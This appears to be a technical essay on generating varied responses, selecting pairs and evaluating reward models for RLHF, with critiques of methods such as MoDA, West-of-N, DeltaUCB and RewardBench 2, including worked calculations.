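DARLING mostly prevented a loss of variety in the 8-billion-parameter model. With Llama 3.3 70B, it raised the number of different answers from 2.95 to 4.26, while ordinary GRPO lowered the number to 2.31. These counts are somewhat biased in DARLING's favour because its classifier was trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's scoring classifier. A separate count of different four-word phrases also rose, but by less.

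One of the paper's examples suggests a drawback that win rates may miss. A user asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training, it named three different shops in four answers, but followed each with a long explanation that the user had asked it to leave out.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which rewards diversity only in responses that meet a quality threshold. It sets the threshold for each prompt by scoring five responses from the original model. During training, the model answers each prompt six times under the instructions "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". A response that meets the threshold gets a bonus in proportion to its distance from the most similar of the other five, so duplicates get no bonus. Separate penalties discourage the model from writing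 too much, switching language or mentioning its role.

With Qwen3 8B, MoDA reached a mean embedding distance of 0.48, compared with 0.27 for the best DivPO model, and its average score on general tests was 7 points higher. MoDA's training rewards something close to this distance, so the test scores are the more independent evidence. They suggest that increasing variety need not reduce ability, at least on those tests.

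### Rewards for different wording

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, reward a narrower kind of variety. Their method needs a reference answer for each question but no reward model. The model reasons, gives its own answer, and then calculates the average probability per token of both the reference and its own answer. Call these p_ref and p_own. The reward is

0.99 · p_ref + 0.01 · (p_ref − p_own)

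but the second term counts only when the difference is positive and no larger than a tenth of p_ref. If p_ref is 0.80, an answer with a p_own of 0.75 earns a bonus of 0.0005, and one with a p_own of 0.60 earns none. The limit is there to keep the answer's meaning close to the reference.

Adding the bonus to training raised Qwen2.5 7B's average from 50.0 to 51.3 on six reasoning tests and from 37.0 to 46.5 on seven tests of logic, programming and writing. The model's scores fell by 1.4 points on MATH-500 and 0.4 on MMLU-Pro, where answers are more standardised. The large gain is surprising because the bonus is never more than about a thousandth of the reward. The bonus could matter when p_ref is nearly the same for all eight attempts at a question, since GRPO compares the attempts with one another. The results also depended on the bonus's weight. On three of the tests, the average was 59.2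 without the bonus, 62.6 with a weight of 0.01, and 60.2 with a weight of 0.05.

Huang and colleagues checked *DARL* for diversity by measuring the probability of reworded reference answers with the same meaning. This makes *DARL* a poor template for reward-model data, which needs responses that differ in substance. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) points to a similar but wider problem in mathematics, where diversity rewards often use likelihood, embedding distance or token overlap. Two solutions can differ on all three measures and still use the same method.

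Other methods encourage variety without measuring how texts differ. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes FlowRL, which trains the model to match a distribution based on reward instead of maximising average reward. If the target depends on reward alone, equally good answers should become equally likely, whereas ordinary KL-penalised training preserves the starting model's imbalance. The survey also describes bonuses for rare final answers. On a maths problem with one correct answer, most rare answers will be wrong, so these bonuses could supply a wider range of losing responses.

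### Training compared with prompting

Training the generator takes a lot of compute at the start and little afterwards. Deshpande and colleagues generated 400,000 short stories per model to find their 3,000 pairs, which is as many responses as a dataset would contain with four for each of 100,000 prompts. Huang and colleagues used 32 GPUs for about 45 hours. The planning prompts that Gurung and colleagues tested need no training, but they add a model call for every problem. For a single dataset, prompting will usually take less compute. Training makes more sense when the developer plans several rounds of data collection, because the same generator can supply them all.

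There is little evidence on whether training or prompting works better. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that, when asked for a shade of blue 100 times, MoDA named 40 different shades, the original model 18, and a prompting method based on random strings 16. This comparison covers only one prompt and one prompting method.

Training a generator to vary its answers affects every task, whereas a developer can change a prompt for each one. Variety is useful in condolence messages, but the trained generator may also give different dates for the same treaty. MoDA offers a compromise, since the model is meant to answer normally when the prompt names no role.

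Training can also be combined with prompting. Even if training made four kinds of condolence equally likely, four independent samples would often miss at least one kind, so asking for all four in one prompt or assigning each to a role could still help.

A generator trained to be both good and varied may write too few bad responses for reward-model data. DivPO and MoDA use quality thresholds to avoid rewarding nonsense, but these thresholds also steer the generator away from faults that the reward model needs to recognise. The developer may have to add those faults deliberately or take some responses from the original model.

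The retrained generator's responses are also off-policy if the developer plans to optimise the original model. Making the retrained generator the new policy solves this at first, but ordinary reinforcement learning can then undo the gain in variety. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GRPO with a quality reward alone more than halved the smaller model's variety.

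## Choosing which responses to compare

Suppose a developer has 16 varied condolences for the grief prompt. They form 120 possible pairs, but many pipelines send only one to the judge. If both responses in that pair are secular, the religious reply elsewhere in the set never affects the reward model.

Ideally, the responses in a pair would differ in a way that few other pairs do, have a quality gap wide enough for the judge to label reliably, and both be ones that the policy writes now or could write after training. These aims often conflict. The widest gap is usually between a good response and an obvious failure, which the reward model may already score correctly. Two good condolence messages that express different values are more informative, but they may be hard for the judge to rank. The most unusual responses also tend to be ones the policy rarely writes.

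### Pairing the best response with the worst

*West-of-N*, which Pace and colleagues published in early 2024, is a simple way to widen the quality gap:

1. Train a base preference model on pairs that already have labels.
2. Sample N responses to a new prompt from the policy. Most of the experiments used N = 64.
3. Use the base model to find the best and worst of the N, and label the best as the winner.
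4. Train a new reward model on equal numbers of original and new pairs.

The base model compares two responses at a time. Comparing every pair among the 64 responses would take 2,016 comparisons, so the researchers ran a knockout tournament. After a first round of 32 random pairings, winners and losers competed in separate groups until one response remained in each. This takes 94 comparisons.

The main test used summaries of Reddit posts and an 11-billion-parameter T5 model. The researchers trained the base model on half of the human-labelled pairs and took the new prompts from the other half. To test each reward model, they had it choose the best of 64 summaries. A separate model, trained on held-out human preferences, then compared that choice with a single ordinary summary.

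| Training data | Accuracy on human-labelled pairs | Win rate of chosen summary |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human-labelled pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus pairs of two samples | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

With only two samples, the base model has to label whatever pair comes up, and its mistakes made the new reward model slightly worse. It makes fewer mistakes on the best and worst of 64 samples. Training on these pairs helped at least as much as adding the same number of human-labelled pairs. The method also improved reward models whose original pairs came from a language-model judge, so it can work without human labels. However, gains were smaller where the base model was less accurate. On the Reddit data, the new reward model only matched the base model's score of 72.5 per cent.

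Drawing 64 samples instead of two, then pairing the best with the worst, makes the pairs no more varied in content. Suppose 1 per cent of the policy's condolences are religious, and the base model scores religious and secular replies alike. About 47 per cent of the pools of 64 will contain a religious reply, but all 64 replies have the same chance of being scored best or worst. Only about 2 per cent of the selected pairs will compare a religious reply with a secular one, the same share as sampling only two replies would give.

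As the pool size N grew, the chosen summaries also became less probable under the policy, although at N = 64 they were still far more probable than those in the human-labelled data. Discarding the least probable pairs helped the reward model choose better summaries from the policy's own samples. It raised accuracy on the human-labelled pairs by less than discarding the least confident labels did, perhaps because the summaries in those pairs did not necessarily come from the policy.

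### What the guarantee about labels assumes

Pace and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the accuracy of the labels. Suppose the base model's predicted probability for every pair is within ε of the true probability that labellers would prefer the first response. Then, as N grows without limit, the probability that labellers would prefer the best response to the worst is at least 1 − 2ε. If ε is 0.05, that probability is at least 90 per cent.

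The clearest pair the policy can produce has true probability s, and its predicted probability is at most ε lower, so at least s − ε. The selected pair has the highest predicted probability of any pair the policy can produce, so its prediction is also at least s − ε. Its true probability is at most ε below that prediction, and is therefore guaranteed to be at least s − 2ε.

The last step of the published proof sets s to 1, which assumes the policy can produce a pair on which labellers would always agree. This is a reasonable approximation if the policy sometimes writes nonsense, since a true score difference of 5 gives a probability of 99.3 per cent. But if all its responses to a prompt have true scores within 1 point of one another, s is at most 0.73, and with the same ε the guarantee falls to 63 per cent. If they are within 0.2 points, it falls to 45 per cent, and the method might label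 the worse response as the winner.

Drawing more samples only partly compensates for a policy whose responses are all of similar quality. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 64 responses differ by about 4.7 standard deviations on average. With a standard deviation of 0.1, that is a difference of 0.47, so labellers would prefer the best response to the worst only about 62 per cent of the time, even if the base model ranked the responses perfectly. Drawing a thousand samples would widen the difference to about 0.65, whereas doubling the standard deviation would widen it to about 0.94 with the original 64.

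The guarantee also requires ε to hold for every response, including strange ones. Choosing the highest-scoring response from many tends to select one that the base model overrates. Pace and colleagues saw no sign of this problem with up to 64 samples, but it could occur with a weaker base model or a larger pool.

### Selecting a pair before the judge sees it

West-of-N runs every response through the base model, which is affordable when that model is small but would be expensive with a large judge and impractical with human experts. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), Melikidze and colleagues tested whether software can pick a useful pair before labeling, so that only two responses need labels. This is a form of active learning, which uses the model being trained to help choose which data to label.

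Each of their 30 models answered about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Then 20 small neural networks scored every response. The average of the 20 scores estimated the response's quality, and their standard deviation measured the uncertainty. The software selected one pair of responses for each of 64 prompts, had a large Qwen3 model score both from 1 to 5, and updated the small networks before the next 64 prompts. All 20 networks read the internal activations of an existing reward model, so the selection used that model's training from the start.

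This example uses invented numbers to compare the selection rules. Each range extends one standard deviation on either side of the estimate.

| Response | Estimated score | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.4 | −0.9 to 1.9 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.3 | −1.3 to −0.7 |

DeltaUCB, one of the two new methods, selects the pair with the largest plausible gap, measured from the top of one response's range to the bottom of the other's. Here it selects A and D, which have a gap of 3.5. If the ranges extended two standard deviations instead, it would select C and D, because C could then be the best response.

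The other new method, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), adds randomness. It draws a random number from each response's range and picks the response with the highest number, then draws again and picks the response with the lowest. It usually picks A and D, but about one time in eight it picks B instead of A.

Melikidze and colleagues compared these with three earlier methods for choosing what to compare. InfoMax selects the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, which is B and C. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) makes two rounds of random draws and selects the response with the highest draw in each. MaxMinLCB pairs the response that has the best worst case with the response most likely to beat it. DTS and MaxMinLCB would nearly always select A and B, because they are designed to find the best response.

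The other four methods use no estimates. For each of the nine methods, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO. The last two columns show the gains over the starting model. That model averaged 0.506 on four policy tests and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

| Method | Responses scored per prompt | Average quality gap | Gain, DPO policy | Gain, reward model |
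|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Best of four against another of the four | 4 | 0.94 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Best of 30 against worst | 30 | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
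| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as insignificant. By that standard, DeltaUCB, DRTS and best-against-worst all beat random pairs, and DeltaUCB only just beat best-against-worst. DTS and MaxMinLCB did worse than random pairs because they kept comparing two strong responses.

A wide quality gap between paired responses clearly helps, but it helped DPO policies more than reward models. Switching from random pairs to pairing the best response with the worst more than doubled the policy's gain but raised the reward model's gain by only about a seventh. InfoMax's pairs had only about half the quality gap of random pairs, yet its reward model did at least as well. Something other than the gap must therefore have made those pairs useful, possibly the uncertainty that InfoMax selects for.

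### How large is the benefit for reward models?

DeltaUCB's lead may be smaller than it appears in the table. The researchers tuned up to three settings for each active method to get the best RewardBench 2 score, while random and best-against-worst selection had none to tune. When they repeated the two new methods with five random seeds, the reward model's gain averaged 0.282 for DeltaUCB and 0.277 for DRTS, almost the same as for random pairs. The figure of 0.339 is five standard deviations above DeltaUCB's average, so the repeated runs probably used other settings, which the paper does not give. If so, DeltaUCB's advantage depends on settings that a developer would have to find.

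Results on other prompts are also mixed. The table shows the reward model's gain for four sets of prompts, the third combining the first two.

| Prompts | Random | Best against worst | DRTS | DeltaUCB | Qwen pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.278 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 0.339 | 0.100 |
| Skywork | 0.223 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.262 | 0.129 |
| Combined | 0.269 | 0.325 | 0.309 | 0.292 | 0.153 |
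| Tulu 3 | 0.360 | 0.344 | 0.348 | 0.383 | 0.085 |

Pairing the best response with the worst was the most consistent method, but it is the one that requires scoring all 30 responses. On the Tulu 3 prompts, random pairs did just as well.

According to the abstract, the new methods match or beat earlier ones with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. That figure applies to DPO policies, which did better with 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs than with 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs, roughly a third fewer, to match the results of using the full dataset without active selection.

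Whether that saving matters depends on how hard the labels are to obtain. Generating all the responses took about 600 GPU hours, and so did scoring them. DeltaUCB still needs every response, so it would take about 670 hours: 600 for generation, 40 for scoring two responses per prompt, and 32 for selection. Random selection can choose the two models in advance and generate only their responses, so generation and scoring would take about 80 hours at the same compute per response. Active selection therefore makes sense when people with scarce expertise provide the labels. When a language model provides them, the same compute would be enough to generate and score random pairs for roughly eight times as many prompts.

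### Why the Qwen pairs made a poor reward model

The fixed Qwen pair gave the best DPO policy and by far the worst reward model. The pair's quality gap was wider than that of random pairs, so a narrow gap can't explain the poor reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute it to a lack of diversity, because every comparison is between the same two models. They take the good result for random pairs as further evidence that reward models need diversity more than a wide quality gap.

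The dataset appendix offers limited support for this. It lists how often each method selected each of the 30 models, along with the judge's average scores for winners and losers. Random selection used all the models about equally, while the Qwen method used two. But the appendix does not measure how similar the responses were, and the number of models doesn't establish that. Thirty models can all repeat one idea, while two models may give very different answers if one is much smaller than the other.

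The Qwen method differs from random selection in two other ways. It always labels the larger model's response as the winner, so the reward model can predict every label by recognising which model wrote each response. It also has no judge read the responses, so some labels must be wrong. Most were probably right, since the larger model's responses averaged 4.5 out of 5 and the smaller model's averaged 2.9, but the smaller model may well write the better answer to an easy prompt.

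A better test could use the same two models. A developer could sample two responses from each, pair them both within and across models, and have a judge label every pair. The responses would still come from only two models, but which model wrote a response would no longer determine the label. If the reward model then did well, the original labels would have caused the earlier failure. A second test would pair responses from large and small models across many families and always prefer the larger model's response. If the reward model still did badly, using many sources would not be enough. Melikidze and colleagues ran neither test, so diversity remains one of several possible explanations.

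They varied the pool of models only for DPO policies with pairs selected by DRTS. The gain was 0.112 with all 30 models, 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest, 0.073 with the 15 smallest, and 0.017 with the 15 largest. They conclude that diversity matters more than pool size. But the 15 largest models came from eight different developers. That pool probably lacked bad responses, so the result is stronger evidence about the quality gap than about variety in content.

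### Are near-ties worth labelling?

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for discarding near-ties. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's human-labelled dialogue data and used it to calculate the score difference within each training pair. They kept only the pairs with the largest differences and trained a second reward model on them. They used that second model to train a policy with reinforcement learning.

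Policies improved when their reward models were trained on filtered pairs. According to GPT-4, a Llama 2 7B policy beat the dataset's preferred responses 90 per cent of the time when its reward model was trained on the top 60 per cent of pairs, compared with 80 per cent when it was trained on all of them. Filtering raised the win rate from 64 to 75 per cent for Mistral 7B and from 65 to 70 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model. These are the best results from several filtering levels, but each was also higher than the best result from random subsets of the data. In general, performance began to fall when the filter kept only 40 to 60 per cent of the pairs. Lin and colleagues suggest that the remaining preferences were too uniform, so the reward model learned an oversimplified version of what people want.

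The paper also recommends consistent differences, meaning preferences of similar strength across all pairs. The experiment does not test this separately, because filtering both increased the average difference and narrowed the spread.

The evidence about the reward models themselves is weaker. Their accuracy on held-out pairs hardly changed, but their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability a model gives to the preferred response, rose. If a model is right 70 per cent of the time and all its score differences are 1 point, its calibrated accuracy is 59 per cent. Doubling every score raises that to 65 per cent without changing any ranking. The rise may simply reflect more extreme scores from models trained on pairs with large differences.

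The paper's theoretical argument also has a gap. It measures the error from using a win-or-lose label in place of the true probability p. For one pair, the squared error is (1 − p)² · Δ², where Δ is the score difference. Lin and colleagues average the two factors separately and multiply the averages, which gives

[Var(p) + (1 − E(p))²] · E(Δ²)

The recommendation follows from the first factor being small when preferences are strong and uniform. But averaging the factors separately is valid only if they are uncorrelated, and here each determines the other because p is sigmoid(Δ). The error for a single pair is about 0.002 when Δ is 0.1, 0.072 when Δ is 1, and 0.020 when Δ is 3. The formula therefore supports choosing large differences over moderate ones, but it gives no reason to discard near-ties, which have the smallest error.

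A better reason is that the labels on near-ties may be unreliable. GPT-4 relabelled 512 of the pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the human label less than half the time on the 20 per cent of pairs with the smallest score differences, and 83 per cent of the time on the 20 per cent with the largest.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, reach the opposite conclusion. They want a reward model that predicts the winner of every pair in a collection, using as few labels as possible. For each pair, the current model has an estimated score difference and a margin of error. If the difference is larger than the margin, the model can already identify the winner, and another label adds little. Their simpler algorithm therefore labels the pair with the highest value of

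margin of error − size of the estimated difference

DeltaUCB does nearly the reverse, adding the uncertainty to the estimated difference. In the earlier example with length and accuracy, the reward model had learned weights of (0.5, 0.5), and correcting them required a pair along (1, −1), in which the longer response is less accurate. Suppose the model estimates a difference of 1 with a margin of 0.1 for a familiar pair, and a difference of 0 with a margin of 0.5 for the needed pair. Subtracting the difference from the margin gives −0.9 for the familiar pair and 0.5 for the needed one, so Zhao and Jun's rule selects the needed pair for labelling. Adding them gives 1.1 and 0.5, which favours the familiar pair, and the needed pair would win only if its margin were above 1.1. Best-against-worst ignores the margin, so it would never select the needed pair.

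Another weakness of DeltaUCB is that it measures each response's uncertainty separately. If the small networks differ in how they score religious content, two religious condolences will both have wide score ranges, and DeltaUCB may pair them. Comparing them would not settle how to score religious content, because both contain it.

Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can save many labels. In one of their examples, each pair tests a single feature, and all the features have a weight of 1 except the last, which has a small weight ε. A method that reduces every margin equally needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε², where d is the number of features, while theirs needs d + 1/ε². With 100 features and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their rule needs fewer because it uses most of the labels on the one feature that is hard to judge. They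 also report more accurate reward models than those from earlier active methods on real and synthetic preference data.

The two recommendations conflict mainly because they assume different kinds of labels. Zhao and Jun assume that each label is a fresh random draw from the true probability, so errors average out. Melikidze and colleagues' judge ran at temperature zero, so asking it again would normally produce the same mistake. Pace and colleagues similarly suggest that near-ties may be useful when people label them but not when an imperfect model does. A developer with reliable labels, such as those from experts or from running a program, can use them on near-ties. If the judge is no better informed than the generator, wide gaps are safer, but the reward model will then learn mostly about differences that the judge can already detect easily.

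### Weighting pairs after labelling

A developer can also keep every pair and give some more weight in training. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn a weight for each pair from a smaller set of trusted comparisons. They train a reward model for a number of steps and measure its loss on the trusted set. They then calculate how slightly increasing each pair's weight would have changed that loss, adjust the weights, and repeat. They can also fit a formula that predicts a pair's weight from its embedding, to weight new pairs without repeating the process.

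In the main test, a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model was trained on about 156,000 human comparisons from the website Arena, with science, maths and programming comparisons as the trusted set. With weighting, its loss on new comparisons in those subjects was 0.578, against 0.619 for the best method that selected pairs instead. Weighting cut the loss by 15 per cent compared with ordinary training, which implies that ordinary training gave about 0.68. A reward model that scored every response equally would have a loss of 0.693, so without weighting the model learned almost nothing about these subjects from the Arena data.

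Driss and colleagues also mixed human labels with labels from Gemini 3 Flash. Training on the mixture with learned weights gave a better reward model than training on the human labels alone or on the mixture with equal weights. This is encouraging for self-labelled data because it suggests that a trusted set can be used to identify which of a model's labels to rely on. But the trusted set was sizeable, with 6,796 comparisons labelled by qualified people or automatic checks.

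Weighting also can't add differences that the data lacks. Raising the weight of the few comparisons between religious and secular replies makes them count for more but adds no new labels. If the trusted set has no religious replies, the method gets no signal to give these comparisons more weight.

### Dividing the labels between kinds of pair

None of these selection methods requires the two responses in a pair to differ in content. Melikidze and colleagues list explicit diversity constraints as future work, so developers have little evidence on how to combine variety with a wide quality gap.

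When the judge scores each response separately, the developer has less need to choose which pairs to compare. Scoring four responses labels all six pairs, and scoring 16 labels all 120. Without calling the judge again, the developer can keep the best-against-worst pair and add a pair of the best religious and best secular condolences. The extra pairs share responses and scores, so they add less information than the same number of pairs from different prompts.

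When each label requires a direct comparison, I would start with random pairs, which are easy to choose and produced reasonable reward models on all four collections of prompts. Some of the labels can then go to differences that random pairs rarely contain. Suppose a developer can label 100,000 comparisons on prompts like the grief example. Random pairs would include about 2,000 comparisons of religious and secular replies. Setting aside 10,000 labels for that contrast would raise the total to 11,800 and cut the expected error in its weight by more than half. The other comparisons would lose only a tenth of their labels. Some labels can also go to pairs with wide quality gaps, especially where the judge is weak.

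The developer should not apply a minimum quality gap to the reserved pairs. If labellers are evenly split between religious and secular condolences, the true quality gap is zero, and the filter would remove these comparisons. The training data would then contain no evidence that the two kinds are equally good, and the reward model might score one higher because either kind happens to share some other feature with better or worse responses.

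## Testing whether the reward model became more robust

After changing how responses are generated, a developer needs to know whether the reward model improved and whether the new responses caused the improvement. Published comparisons often change several things at once, as *ActiveUltraFeedback* did with its fixed Qwen pair.

### A comparison that changes only the responses

The developer builds two datasets from the same prompts, one with candidate sets from independent sampling and the other with sets from the new method. The number of pairs, the rule for choosing them, the judge, the reward model's base model and the training settings all stay the same.

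In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to this design. They trained five reward models that differed only in the share of prompts for which both responses came from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The other prompts kept their responses from UltraFeedback's pool of models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, labelled every pair and served as the true reward in the tests. The table shows each reward model's accuracy in per cent.

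| Prompts with on-policy pairs | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 58.7 | 76.2 |

The even mixture scored 2 points lower than on-policy pairs alone on the policy's responses, but almost 13 points higher on the pool's. This is direct evidence from reward models in favour of mixing sources. However, the experiment varied the source of the responses and did not measure their diversity.

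More varied responses often have a wider quality gap too, so the developer could add a third dataset of independent samples, with pairs chosen to match the average gap in the new method's data. If a reward model trained on it does equally well, the gap probably explains the gain. The developer can also retrain every reward model on labels from a more reliable source, such as people or a much stronger model. If variety helps with those labels but not with self-made ones, the judge's errors are cancelling the benefit.

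The test labels should not come from the judge that labelled the training data. Otherwise a reward model that had learned the judge's mistakes, such as the wrong date for a treaty, would get credit for them.

### Which responses to test on

Held-out pairs of ordinary samples from the policy show whether the reward model can still do its main job. Pairs from models that supplied no training data show whether it learned about quality or only about particular models. Rewrites that keep the meaning show whether it relies on wording and format. Responses that the reward model has selected from a large set, or that come from a policy trained on its reward, show how it performs under optimisation.

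If the training method inserts faults into good responses, the test should also contain faults that arose naturally. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared wrong answers that models gave under ordinary prompts with those they gave when told to make subtle errors. Reward models found the natural errors harder to detect, so a test made only of deliberate errors would overstate their accuracy.

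### How many pairs and training runs

Suppose the ordinary reward model is right on 72 per cent of pairs and the new one on 74 per cent. The developer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If each model has its own test set, the number of pairs per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.72 · 0.28 + 0.74 · 0.26) / 0.02²

which is about 7,700. The two numbers in the first bracket come from the normal distribution and correspond to the significance level and the 80 per cent chance.

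Fewer pairs are needed if both models judge the same ones, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. If exactly one model is right on a share q of the pairs, the number needed, n, is roughly 7.84 · q / 0.02², or about 1,960 pairs when q is 10 per cent and 3,920 when it is 20 per cent. The pairs should come from different prompts, since a model's errors on pairs from the same prompt tend to be correlated.

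A large test set cannot remove the variation between training runs. For the largest reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained, results on Reddit summaries had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across runs that differed only in random seed. With that much variation, the developer would need about four runs per dataset to detect a difference of 2 points reliably.

### What RewardBench 2 measures

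RewardBench 2, which the Allen Institute for AI released in June 2025, is a ready-made test with responses from 20 models and from people. About 70 per cent of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six parts (factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic), the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

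The sixth part, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread within the correct group. Suppose it gives "red" 3.0, "green" 1.0 and "brown" 0.5. The ranking is right, but the two correct answers are 2.0 apart, while "green" is only 0.5 above "brown". Training a policy on these scores would mostly teach it to say "red".

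Ties is therefore the most relevant part of RewardBench 2 for a developer who wants the policy to keep several good answers, but it is easy to leave out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used RewardBench 2 without Ties because that part did not fit a test of choosing the best of four answers.

Malik and colleagues also trained about 120 reward models, using two preference datasets. Whenever they trained the same base model on each dataset alone and on both together, the combination gave the best Ties score. Reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62 and 56 with the separate datasets and 88 with the combination. But the combined dataset was also larger, and cutting down either dataset made the reward models worse, so the gain may have come from size rather than variety.

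### How well the score predicts use in training

The earlier study *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues tested the new benchmark in two ways.

The researchers first had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses on seven tasks. The average score of the chosen responses correlated at 0.87 with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score. They used a weaker generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because stronger models got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice hardly mattered. A developer who tests a reward model on a policy whose responses are very similar would have the same problem.

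They then used 17 reward models to train the same generator with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before this training, the generator averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows the range of results for each group of reward models.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine based on Tulu 3 8B, matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
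| Three weak ones based on Tulu 3 8B | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two based on Tulu 3 8B, other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Very low benchmark scores predicted poor policies, but in the first group a reward model scoring 49.8 led to as good a policy as one scoring 68.7. The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing responses, yet they barely improved the policy.

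Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. Lineage here includes post-training, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained base model and differ only in their post-training. However, all 17 runs started from the same policy. Without a run that uses the Llama-based reward models to train a Llama policy, we can't rule out that those reward models worked poorly for some other reason.

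However, sharing a lineage can bias the reward model toward the policy's responses. In a separate test on responses from eight models, reward models ranked responses from their own base model or its close relatives slightly higher than other reward models did. In self-labelled data, this preference could add to the judge's preference for its own writing. A developer comparing two datasets should use the same base model from the policy's lineage for both, then check the results on responses from unrelated models.

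### Rewriting the responses without changing their meaning

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. Some changes add quotation marks or typos, some paraphrase the text, and some rename variables in code. The researchers tested ten leading reward models. Of the seven that output a score directly, the most accurate model on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

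The benchmark's maths problems were flawed because every correct solution put the answer in a box and every incorrect one put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent. The model had partly learned to recognise the format, much as a reward model can learn to recognise the author of a response.

They also tried two ways of making a reward model more robust, both using paraphrases of the training responses. One adds each paraphrase as an extra example with the original's score. The other penalises the reward model for scoring the two versions differently:

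(r(y) − s)² + α · (r(y) − r(y′))²

Here s is the human score, y′ is the paraphrase of response y, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows percentage accuracy on two parts of the benchmark before and after the changes.

| Training | Chat, before → after | Reasoning, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6 → 78.3 | 86.6 → 65.9 |
| Paraphrases as extra examples | 93.0 → 80.8 | 85.2 → 67.0 |
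| Penalty on score differences | 90.5 → 82.6 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

More varied wording helped this reward model a little. An explicit penalty helped more but somewhat lowered accuracy on the original pairs. The benefit extended to changes other than paraphrasing. When each reward model chose the best of 64 responses, a language-model judge preferred the choices of the model trained with the penalty. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses the same benchmark to compare other robust training methods.

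A rewrite test cannot detect whether the training data lacked responses that differ in substance. A reward model trained without comparisons between religious and secular condolences may score every paraphrase of each consistently and still rank the two wrongly. The developer also needs test pairs that differ in the features the new method was meant to add.

### Drawing the overoptimisation curve

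A reward model can pass all these tests and still fail on the responses it scores highest. To check for this, the developer gradually increases optimisation against the reward model and compares its score with true quality.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the standard version of this test in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every response would be too expensive, so a "gold" reward model labels the training pairs in their place and later provides the true scores. The reward model being tested is called the proxy. Later studies keep this design with newer models, such as ArmoRM in Razin, Wang and colleagues' work. The design's weakness is that the gold model has biases too. If it scores long answers too highly, a proxy that learns the same bias will appear robust.

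The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original policy has a simple formula. For any response, let u be the share of the policy's responses that score lower. For a single random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its probability density is N · u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, and since the average of log u is −1/N,

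KL = log N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

This assumes that no two responses have the same score. The result is 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16, 3.17 at N = 64 and 4.55 at N = 256.

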